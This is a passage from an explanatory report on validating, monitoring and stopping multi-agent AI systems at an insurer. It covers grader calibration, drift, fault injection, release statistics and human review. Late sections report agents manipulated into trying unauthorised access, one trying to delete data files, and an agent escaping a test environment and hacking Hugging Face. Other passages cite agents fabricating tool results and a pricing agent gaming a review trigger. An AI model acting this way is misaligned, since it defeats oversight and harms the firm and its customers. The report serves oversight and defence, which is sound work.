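Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If the intake agent handles 95% of cases correctly, the grader approves 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87% of them. The correction recovers the true figure:

(0.87 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.95.

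If accuracy falls to 90%, the raw score drops only to 84%, so raw scores also understate the decline.

The correction takes a fair amount of human work. In one example with these error rates, Lee and colleagues calculate that someone in the insurer's position would need about 200 human-graded cases to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many cases the model grades. They suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong cases, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

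Ten points may be good enough for general quality, but it is useless for rare breaches. The detector in the earlier example flags about 2.5% of all actions. Correcting for its true false-alarm rate of 2% gives a breach rate of 0.5%. If the insurer had mismeasured the false-alarm rate as 2.4%, the estimate would be below 0.1%. A grader can point auditors to suspicious cases, but a random audit is better for estimating how many breaches there are.

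A grader's accuracy also depends on whose work it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders' accuracy with J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Subject | Grader | J for Gemma 3 answers | J for Qwen 2.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
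| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

When a grader's quality differs this much, reusing one model's calibration for another can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected scores ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. In some simulations, scores corrected this way were less accurate than the raw scores. The tests used exam questions, so they do not show how large the differences would be for agents' traces.

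For the insurer, the danger arises when a supplier replaces a model. Suppose the new intake model is right in 90% of cases, down from 95%, but explains its mistakes so fluently that the grader recognises only 30% of them instead of 70%. The raw score is 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 70% = 88%. Correcting this with the old calibration gives 96.7%, so the insurer would see an improvement although accuracy had fallen. People therefore need to grade a new set of cases after every change of model.

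That set must also include the kinds of case that matter. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate graders for different groups of cases, but warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. The method also inherits any flaws in the human labels. If the insurer's set contains no buildings in flood zones, a good overall result provides no evidence about those buildings.

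Like reviewing agents, graders can make the same errors as the agents they grade. The insurer should therefore measure specificity on real mistakes its agents have made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

### Studies of drift in agents

Research on drift in language-model agents is recent, and some of its most striking figures come from simulations. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) distinguishes gradual departure from the original task, breakdown in coordination between agents, and new, unintended strategies. Rath simulated 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and agents that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These projections depend on the simulation's assumptions, so an insurer can't use them to predict when its own agents will deteriorate.

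The study is more useful as a list of things to measure. Its 12 measures include the number of messages a handoff takes, the order in which agents use their tools and the share of interactions that need human correction. Rath combines them into an index from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Such an index can hide a serious fault. The handoff measure makes up one twelfth of the total, so if it fell to zero while the others stayed perfect, the index would still be about 0.92. The insurer would do better to set a separate alarm for each important measure.

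*Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a drift detector for agents in production, but reports its accuracy on 100 prompts its developers wrote by hand. The detector scored an AUC of 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen deviating prompt receives a higher drift score than a randomly chosen normal one 92% of the time. The developers caution that real prompts may differ. Even if the AUC were the same in production, most alarms could still be false where deviations are rare.

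*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) uses real conversations with deployed assistants in one of its datasets. They all come from one of the researchers, so they show one person's ordinary use, not an organisation's work. An insurer therefore has little published evidence from comparable systems and needs to collect its own reference data from the first day of use.

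### From an alarm to an action

An alarm is useful only if someone has to respond to it. The Financial Stability Board prefers firms to set thresholds before they see results, because they may be tempted to accept a poor result afterwards. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which deals with updates to suppliers' models, proposes separate thresholds for different categories of risk. Crossing one triggers a response such as changing the prompt, revising the workflow, switching to a fallback or validating the system again.

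The insurer's thresholds below are starting points, which it should adjust once it knows how often each alarm turns out to be false.

| Alarm | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|
| PSI for trades or building ages above 0.1 | Chief actuary | Compare 50 records with the original forms; if the buildings really have changed, check that the loss model covers them |
| Acceptance rate up by more than 5 points, with z above 3 | Head of property underwriting | Compare similar buildings; refer new cases in any group where the rise has no explanation |
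| More than 15% of quotes within 2 points of the lower premium limit | Head of property pricing | Freeze the pricing agent's learning and quote the actuarial premium |
| Rejected handoffs at twice the normal rate | Head of operations | Look for a new model, prompt or form; return to the previous version if possible |
| Cumulative sum of override rates above 5 | Head of property underwriting | Read the overridden cases and sort them by cause |
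| One confirmed breach of a hard limit | Head of property underwriting | Refer all similar cases, trace the cause and search past contracts for the same error |
| Grader recognises fewer than 70% of known errors | Actuary responsible for validation | Stop using the grader's scores and have people grade a new set of cases |
| Fires more than two standard deviations above the expected number | Chief actuary | Survey a sample of insured buildings and review the loss model |

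## Testing the whole system and approving changes

Many alarms lead to a repair, such as a new prompt or a refitted model, and repairing one agent can disrupt the others. Suppose the insurer updates the intake agent, and the new version records insured values in thousands of dollars, as many brokers do. The new version passes its own tests because it copies every value correctly. The action check has also passed its own tests, but it compares the recorded number with 5,000,000. A warehouse worth $6.2 million appears as 6,200, so the check allows the binding agent to accept it. Only a test that runs the programs together would reveal the mismatch.

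### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Reid and colleagues write in their 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They base this on argument and earlier studies, not on measurements of their own. The formal proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* shows that safe agents can form an unsafe system, but it does not show how often this happens in business.

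*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured one such effect. Four agents, acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, took turns judging each of 5,760 synthetic loan applications. Each agent saw what the earlier ones had written, and the last one decided. The researchers changed only the order of the agents, keeping the model, prompts and applications the same.

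| Model in all four roles | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

The effect of order disappeared when the four agents judged separately and a fifth combined their verdicts. But the smallest model then approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores.

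The measurements by Bajaj and colleagues don't support their broad conclusion that safety depends on how agents are connected and not on the scale or alignment of the models. The larger Llama model was much less sensitive to order than the smaller one, and it still distinguished good from bad credit when a fifth agent combined the verdicts. The paper's main text also gives narrower ranges than its appendix, which is the source of the table's figures. The models date from 2024, and approval rates don't show which order produced better decisions. The experiment still shows that a firm can't infer a system's approval rate from tests of its individual agents, so the insurer should treat a change in what each agent sees, or when, as a change to the system.

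### Replay and simulation

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that increase the possible harm. The insurer can start with a replay, running last year's 12,000 applications through the new version and comparing its decisions with the old ones. A replay is quick, puts no customer at risk and would have caught the warehouse recorded as 6,200, but it covers only situations that have already occurred.

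A replay also cannot show how customers would have responded to a different price. The bakery's owner bought cover at $13,800, but if the new pricing agent quotes $14,600, the insurer cannot tell whether the owner would still have bought it. A customer who refused $13,800 would presumably have refused $14,600 too. So if 1,000 past quotes led to 550 contracts and the new version charges everyone more, the insurer can infer the 450 refusals, but its profit depends on how many of the 550 buyers would have paid the higher price.

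A simulation fills this gap with invented customers. The insurer runs its real agents, permissions and action check in an artificial market, where it can change competitors' prices or simulate ten years of trading. Because agents behave differently from run to run, Reid and colleagues advise repeating each simulation. They also advise rewording prompts slightly to see whether the outcome changes. The main weakness is that the customers behave as the designers assumed. A simulation would reveal the losses on badly wired bakeries only if the designers had included wiring that the agents cannot see.

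To allow for such gaps, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of four, a rate of 0.5% becomes 2%. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement. Multiplying does not help if the simulation produces no failures, because the result is still zero. In that case, the insurer can multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead. After a thousand runs without a failure, that bound is about 0.3%, which the factor raises to 1.2%.

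### Deliberate faults

Waiting for rare failures in a simulation is inefficient, so engineers cause them on purpose. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), this practice, called fault injection, has become a standard way to test dependable systems because it makes failures controllable and repeatable. The tester runs the same case with and without one fault and compares the results. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that holds every tool response constant except one, so the tester can attribute any difference in the results to the fault. As with reruns of a failed case, the insurer should run both versions several times.

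| Injected fault | Acceptable response | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Roof year missing from the record | Ask the broker or refer | An agent fills in a plausible year |
| Form gives 2013, building register gives 1995 | Refer with both values | An agent picks one and drops the other |
| Flood map returns an empty result without an error | Refer | An agent reads "no result" as "no flood zone" |
| Risk agent does not answer | Wait, then refer | Pricing agent uses the estimate for another building |

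*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports an experiment with two sizes of model, three kinds of agent software and three fault-injection conditions. Tool faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model, one of two OpenAI open models, was six times the size of the other but kept no greater share of its normal score. The choice of agent software made more difference than model size. The larger model still completed 91.1% of its tasks under faults, so a firm that counted only completed tasks could miss most of the damage. Many of the injected faults were permanent, so the fall in scores probably overstates the effect of a brief outage.

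Faults without an error message deserve the most attention. *AgentCheck* tested five agent configurations and found that their main weakness was bad data that came without an error message, not crashes. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes make up a result even when they see an error message, and a truncated result gives them no error to react to. The insurer should therefore test the empty flood map as well as an offline one.

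These tests show how a system responds to a fault, but not how often the fault will occur. They also cover only the faults that the tester can inject. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can disturb messages between agents, calls to models and calls to tools, but not yet agents' memory. An insurer using it would need a separate test for a false note about a broker in an agent's memory.

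### Live applications

In shadow operation, the new version receives live applications, but the insurer acts only on the old version's decisions. A month of this gives about 1,000 comparisons on current forms, buildings and workloads. It could reveal, for example, that the new version is too slow on Monday mornings. It cannot show how customers respond to the new prices. It also doesn't test whether the new version issues contracts correctly, because the insurer has disconnected that version from the contract system.

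In a limited release, the new version handles a small share of real applications. This is the first test that includes customers' reactions and the first that can harm customers. Reid and colleagues warn that staff often supervise a pilot more closely than they will supervise normal use, which can hide poor coordination between agents. If underwriters correct bad handoffs every day during the pilot, the insurer will learn little about what happens after they stop. The insurer should run the last part of the pilot with its normal staffing.

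### Which changes need which approval

Running all these tests on every change would be too slow, especially since some changes happen after every quote. The insurer can sort changes into three classes in advance.

| What changes | Automatic within approved bounds | Retest of the whole system | Full validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing agent's estimates | Updates within the approved step size | Larger step size; refit with the same inputs | New inputs or a new measure of success |
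| Risk agent's model | None | Yearly refit by the same method | New method or source of data |
| Memory | Notes on where a broker's form puts a field | Clearing the store or importing many notes | Letting another agent read the notes |
| Prompt | None | New wording for the same task | New task or new power to decide |
| Tool | None | New source that agents can only read | Tool that lets an agent act |
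| Guideline | None | Tighter limit | Looser limit or new class of business |
| Supplier's model | None | New settings for the same model | New model |

A retest consists of replay, fault injection and a short period of shadow operation. Full validation adds simulation, a limited release and review by an independent reviewer who can block the change.

The insurer allows few automatic changes because small edits can have large effects. Reid and colleagues say that someone who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. Even automatic notes need limits, so the insurer could require each one to cite a page of a form and could delete any that no person confirms within 90 days.

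A tighter guideline also needs a retest, although it looks harmless. If the insurer lowered the roof limit from 20 years to 15, many more cases would wait for an inspection, and they might arrive faster than surveyors could handle them. After a serious loss, the head of underwriting may still need to tighten a rule the same day and retest afterwards.

As in monitoring for drift, the insurer should compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that passed full validation. If twelve monthly refits each lower the average premium by half a percentage point, the total drop is six points.

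### Updates approved in advance

Medical devices provide a precedent for approving updates in advance. A US law of December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts, which the insurer could adapt for its pricing agent.

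| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the pricing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific planned changes | Updates after each quote; quarterly refit with the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How to develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks set in advance | Replay of 12,000 applications, fault tests, one month in shadow operation |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how to reduce the risks | Quicker response to competitors; risk of underpricing; surveys of a sample of buildings |

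In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA advises makers to limit a plan to a few specific changes that they can verify. It will consider updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them. A change to the plan itself will generally need a new authorisation. Otherwise a maker could widen its own permission step by step.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same preset targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version within subgroups of patients. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*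 reports plans for such updates in only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency cleared or approved in 2024.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan covers only changes that the maker can foresee. The insurer can foresee a quarterly refit, but not what its supplier's next model will be like. The EU's AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in its first one, but it does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A lender that scores individuals would have to decide how much detail to include before its duties begin.

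The precedent is weaker for insurance because a pricing agent changes which customers the insurer gets, while a diagnostic program does not usually change which patients have the disease. The FDA can also take legal action against a maker that departs from its plan, whereas the insurer would be enforcing its own plan on itself. The insurer can make the plan harder to ignore by configuring its software to load only versions the validator has approved.

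### Releasing the retrained pricing agent

Suppose the insurer has retrained its pricing agent to take a building's age into account. This is a new input, so the agent needs full validation. It has passed every test up to shadow operation, and the insurer now plans a limited release.

The new version can only choose premiums within the permitted range, but it could still raise the number of breaches. If the intake agent misreads an old roof as new, the risk agent may underestimate the expected loss, and the quote will be lower than competitors'. A version that offers bigger discounts on seemingly sound buildings would win more of these misread cases. The share of contracts that break the roof rule would then rise, even though the intake and binding agents had not changed.

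Suppose audits against the original documents find a breach of some rule in 1% of accepted contracts, and the insurer wants to detect a rise to 2%. The number of contracts it needs from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two versions are equally good, the test wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test misses a real doubling 20% of the time. The required sample size depends heavily on how large the change is.

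| Change in breach rate | Contracts needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 1% to 3% | 770 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

The insurer accepts about 600 applications a month. If each version handles half, it will take nearly eight months for each to reach 2,300 contracts, and auditors will have to check all 4,600. If the new version handles only 10%, it will need more than three years to reach 2,300. A 10% release is still useful for the first month because it can expose gross faults. Auditors checking the new version's 60 contracts from that month would almost certainly notice a breach rate of 10%. If the rate were 2%, there would be a 30% chance that none of the 60 contained a breach.

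The software should randomly assign each address to one of the two versions and send every application for that address to the same version. Otherwise a broker could resubmit an application for the same building until it reached the version that quoted the lower price.

Waiting eight months before looking at the results would be irresponsible, but each additional look raises the risk of a false alarm. If the versions are equally good and the insurer tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, it will find a false difference in about 14% of releases. Lowering the threshold to 1.6% at each of the five looks brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. To keep 80% power, the insurer must then be ready to collect up to about 2,850 contracts per version, which takes nine and a half months.

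The insurer writes its stopping rule before the release begins:

- Return to the earlier version at once if a customer receives a premium outside the permitted range, because the agent should have had no way to choose it.
- Return to the earlier version if the new one has a higher breach rate at any of the five looks, with a p-value below 1.6%. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the versions are equally good.
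- Approve the new version only after the fifth look, and only if the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of one percentage point or more.
- In any other case, keep the earlier version.

The approval condition prevents the common mistake of treating two versions as equivalent because the difference between them is not statistically significant. Suppose the final count is 28 breaches for the old version and 43 for the new one. The difference is not significant, but the confidence interval extends to an increase of 1.1 points, which means that the breach rate may have doubled. The new version therefore fails. Fixing the date of approval also prevents a manager who wants the release from checking every week and approving it when the results happen to look good.

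To return to the earlier version, the insurer has to have saved that version's program, estimates and settings, and the format of the records it reads. It should rehearse the return on a test copy. Returning does not cancel the contracts the new version sold, so the insurer should check those files first for misread roofs.

### Models whose makers withhold the details

The intake and binding agents are harder to validate because their supplier does not disclose how it trained the model or what it changed between versions. An independent reviewer can still test the model on the insurer's cases. The reviewer cannot tell whether the supplier trained the model on a public test, and a high public score may reflect memorised answers, so the insurer needs its own test set of real forms with known answers and a contract that bars the supplier from training on them.

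The insurer can run 200 of those forms through the model every night to detect unannounced changes. It can also negotiate for notice before the supplier withdraws a version, and for a long enough overlap between the old and new versions to compare them. The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists business continuity among the risks of third-party AI, so the insurer should test a fallback, such as a second supplier's model or staff who read the forms, before it needs one.

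American regulators of medical devices face the same difficulty. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) requested comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. Many of these devices rely on other companies' models, which makes it hard to attribute an error to the device itself, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the agency has proposed a special file on the underlying model as one solution. Existing files of this type let a supplier give the regulator confidential information without showing it to the device maker. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that the device's sponsor would still have to show independently that the device is safe and effective.

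An insurer could ask an outside auditor to inspect a supplier's records under a confidentiality agreement, but few insurers are important enough customers to insist on it. If the reviewer cannot get enough evidence, the remaining option is to give the model less to do, so that the reviewer needs to know much less about it. The insurer could let the supplier's model extract facts that a program then compares with public registers, and leave acceptance to ordinary code and underwriters.

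### Agents that change faster than anyone can validate them

Learning also complicates the trial of the pricing agent, which needs more than nine months to show whether one version has doubled the breach rate. If both versions keep learning, the result describes an average over many successive versions of each, since an agent that updates monthly would change nine times in that period. The insurer can get a clear result by freezing both, but then neither can respond to competitors during the trial.

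Periodic validation therefore cannot measure every version of an agent that learns continually, but it can test the limits within which the agent learns. The validator could set the pricing agent's estimates so that it always quotes the lowest permitted premium, then the highest, then the lowest for bakeries only, and run the whole system in simulation each time. If the insurer could not afford one of the results, it should narrow the range of permitted premiums. Testing the extremes is not enough, however, because the badly wired bakeries caused a loss at only 8% below the actuarial premium.

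The insurer can also slow the agent down. It could collect a month of updates, replay past applications with the new estimates, and then release the updates together. Besides scheduled validations, it could call in the validator whenever the average premium has moved three points since the last full review. Both measures cost some profit when the market moves quickly.

Monitoring after release has to catch what testing misses. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This works best when harm shows quickly and the organisation can undo it. Property insurance suits this poorly because contracts last a year and a mistake may take longer than that to show up in claims. The insurer can limit its exposure by capping the number of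 contracts a changed version may sell, for example at 300, until auditors have checked a sample of them.

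## Human review and stopping the system

When auditors check contracts after the sale, any mistakes they find are in promises the insurer has already made. People can also act earlier by approving an action before it takes effect, or by watching the agents work and interrupting them.

| When people act | What they can prevent | Main weakness | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action (approval) | The action itself | The case has to wait for a person | An underwriter decides whether to accept a $5.2 million furniture shop |
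| During operation (supervision) | Further actions of the same kind | Someone has to notice in time | A duty underwriter sees acceptances double within an hour and suspends them |
| Afterwards (review) | A repeat of the mistake | The harm may already have happened | An auditor compares accepted files with the original forms |

The Financial Stability Board used similar categories in its June draft. With a "human-in-the-loop", a person approves every decision, which the board thought might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed. A "human-on-the-loop" intervenes periodically or when necessary. A "human-in-command" decides how much autonomy the system has and sets its limits. The board intended this for highly autonomous systems such as agents. The draft also included appeals by customers. Without appeals, the insurer would rarely get evidence that a refusal was wrong.

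Supervision works only if the supervisor has time to intervene. If the binding agent notifies the broker of an acceptance within a second, a supervisor can stop only the next one. The insurer could hold each acceptance for two hours before notifying the broker, so that the duty underwriter can still withdraw it.

### Choosing what needs approval

According to CNA, the board asks firms in its final text of October 2026 to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom reports that the level of oversight a use needs depends on its materiality and risk, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. Each firm has to choose its own thresholds.

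The board attributed its changes on agents, including stronger recommendations and the removal of a comparison with "synthetic employees", to feedback on the draft, growing interest from financial firms and the distinct risks of agents. The replacement wording, that agents do not reason like humans, suggests a more specific reason for removing the comparison. Personnel controls rely on good employees recognising when a case is strange and asking about it, so a manager can give more freedom to someone who has handled 500 ordinary files well. The same record is weaker evidence about an agent, which may handle one type of case dependably and fail at another that a person would consider similar. Approval triggers should therefore depend mainly on the action and the case, and less on the agent's past success.

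| Basis for the trigger | Condition that sends a case to an underwriter |
|---|---|
| Consequence | Insured value above $5 million, counting all contracts at the address |
| Reversibility | Any change to a contract that the insurer could not undo the next day |
| Novelty | Fewer than 20 earlier contracts in the same trade, or a type of document the intake agent has not read before |
| Uncertainty | Two sources disagree about a fact that decides the case |

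These conditions add to the referrals that the action check already creates. The uncertainty trigger fires when sources conflict, rather than when an agent reports low confidence, because an agent's own confidence can be misleading. The intake agent recorded the print shop's roof year as "found", so a trigger based on the agent's confidence would not have fired. The board's draft mentions confidence scores as one way to trigger human review. Before relying on these scores, the insurer should check that they match actual accuracy, so that about 190 of 200 values with a stated confidence of 95% are correct.

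Where the guideline does not already require a referral, a simple comparison helps to set the threshold. Review pays for itself if

chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × loss from the error > cost of the review.

Suppose a review costs an insurer $40 and a wrong acceptance costs it $8,000. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds $40 ÷ (0.70 × $8,000) = 0.7%. If they catch only 30%, the threshold rises to 1.7%. The insurer therefore needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch before it can choose sensible triggers for review.

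A learning agent may also adapt to a trigger. Suppose an underwriter must approve any quote more than 10% below the actuarial premium, and some customers go elsewhere while they wait. The pricing agent then wins more often at 9.9% below than at 10.1%, so its quotes may cluster just short of the trigger. The insurer should watch for this and send a random sample of those quotes to an underwriter.

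### How many cases reviewers can handle

Triggers also have to be set so that reviewers can handle the number of cases referred to them. Suppose a consumer lender, much larger than the insurer, has agents that make 2,000 decisions a day and refer 20% of them, or 400 cases. At six minutes each, these cases take 40 hours to review. If each reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, the lender needs seven reviewers (40 ÷ 6 ≈ 6.7).

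Seven reviewers can handle 420 cases a day, which leaves little margin. If referrals vary only by chance, they will exceed 420 on about one day in eight. If one reviewer is ill, the other six can handle only 360 cases, leaving 40 unreviewed at the end of the day.

Suppose referrals rise to 30%, or 600 cases a day. The same seven reviewers have 2,520 minutes a day between them, which leaves 4.2 minutes a case. If they still take six minutes, 180 cases are left over each day, and after a five-day week the queue holds 900, more than two days' work. The lender would need ten reviewers to keep up at six minutes a case.

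Shorter reviews can do more harm than the change in minutes suggests. Suppose 5% of referred cases contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors when they have six minutes a case. They then miss four of the 20 daily errors. If the number of cases rises by 50%, review time falls to 4.2 minutes and the catch rate drops to 60%, they miss 12 of 30, three times as many. These catch rates are invented, and a lender would have to measure its own.

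Referrals also tend to surge when the agents are least reliable, because several of the insurer's responses to monitoring alarms send whole groups of cases to underwriters. Without a rule for handling the backlog, reviewers will probably just read faster, so the insurer should decide beforehand what happens when the queue exceeds one day's work. It could slow the agents down or deal with the most consequential cases first, and it should tell brokers to expect a delay.

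### Whether reviewers improve decisions

Even reviewers with enough time may accept a wrong recommendation because a machine made it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put breast X-rays into standard diagnostic categories. The radiologists saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

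| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was usually wrong after a bad suggestion. About three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than a firm would tolerate in a working system. Rarer errors might be harder to notice, because reviewers would have more reason to trust the system.

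Training does not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. One group could consult language model advice that had no planted errors, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. The experiment was small, and the second group's average includes the three cases without planted errors.

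These experiments measure the damage from bad advice, but a firm also has to know whether people and AI together do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as an underwriter does with a referral.

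Whether combining people with an AI improved accuracy depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who are more accurate than the AI seem better at judging when to overrule it. This supports sending underwriters the cases they handle better, such as a surveyor's ambiguous letter, and leaving calculations to a program.

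None of these experiments involved commercial underwriters, who can telephone a broker or order an inspection. But they do suggest changing the insurer's screen so that an underwriter can read the original documents and record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply adding explanations did, but participants liked them less. Underwriters under time pressure might look for ways around such designs.

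Reviewers also need an incentive to disagree with the agent. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board describes oversight as meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it suggests performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions. If the insurer pays underwriters by the number of files they close, approving the agent's recommendation is the quickest way to earn more. The board also recommends that staff who helped design the system should not monitor it.

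### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The insurer can test underwriters with planted files, just as it tests reviewing agents. Airports test their screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The insurer should tell underwriters that some files are planted, but not which ones, and set the contract system to reject any planted file that an underwriter approves.

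Suppose underwriters catch 16 of 20 planted errors. Their estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. A small insurer can therefore judge its whole team over a year, but can hardly judge one underwriter over a month. It also has to count how often underwriters object to correct files, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

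The board's draft suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. If underwriters approve 98% of cases but catch only two in ten planted errors, they are probably not reading the files properly.

Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the insurer plants errors in one file in five, its underwriters may become more alert than they would be in ordinary work. Planting a few errors all year gives a more realistic measure and may keep the underwriters more alert.

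The same files allow a fair comparison between people and reviewing agents. An agent reads its fiftieth file as quickly as its first and costs less than an underwriter. However, it may miss the same problems as the agent it reviews, and a sentence in the file may mislead both. An underwriter gets tired, but can notice that a broker's story makes no sense and call the customer.

Suppose underwriters catch 70 of 100 planted errors and a reviewing agent catches 80. If their misses were independent, about 6 errors would escape both (0.30 × 0.20 = 6%). If 15 escape both, the underwriters and the agent tend to miss the same errors, and the second review adds less than its 80% catch rate suggests. The insurer should also not have the agent label files "cleared" before an underwriter sees them, because the label is another recommendation the underwriter may accept too readily. The agent can instead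 flag suspicious files and leave the rest unmarked.

In its draft, the board calls using AI to support human monitoring "AI-in-the-loop" and expects it to become more useful as firms run more systems. Under the draft, the firm and its people remain ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

### When harm is faster than people

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software to send orders to stock exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician had not copied the new code to one of the firm's eight servers, and that server started a function the firm no longer used. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

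Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not act on them. During trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made things worse because those servers then started the old function too.

Knight's program was ordinary software that did not learn, but the same calculation applies to agents:

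actions before the stop = actions per hour × hours until someone notices and stops them.

The insurer accepts about 29 applications on a working day, so a fault discovered after five working days affects up to about 145 contracts. If a broker's program submitted 200 applications an hour through a ten-hour night and the binding agent accepted them all, the insurer would have 2,000 new contracts by morning. A cap set in advance, which automatically stops the contract system after 50 acceptances a day, would limit that number to 50 even while staff are asleep.

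When a fault occurs, staff should also first cut the system's connection to the outside world. They can look for the cause once the system can do no more harm. Knight's staff changed the software while it was still trading, and their mistaken diagnosis increased the loss.

### Stopping step by step

The board's draft describes a "kill switch" as anything from complete shutdown to a gradual change from autonomous to human operation. If the pricing agent's discounts drift, the insurer can freeze that agent's learning and leave the other agents running. If the intake agent has a fault, the insurer needs to stop more of the system because every later agent uses the intake record.

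Suppose the supplier's new intake model goes live on a Monday morning and starts copying the "last renovation" date into the roof-year field. An auditor notices at 10:00 on Wednesday, after the insurer has accepted about 60 applications.

1. **Revoke permissions.** The duty underwriter cancels the binding agent's access at the contract system, along with any approvals it has not yet used. An instruction to stop would work only if the agent obeyed it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in the board's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as CNA reports.
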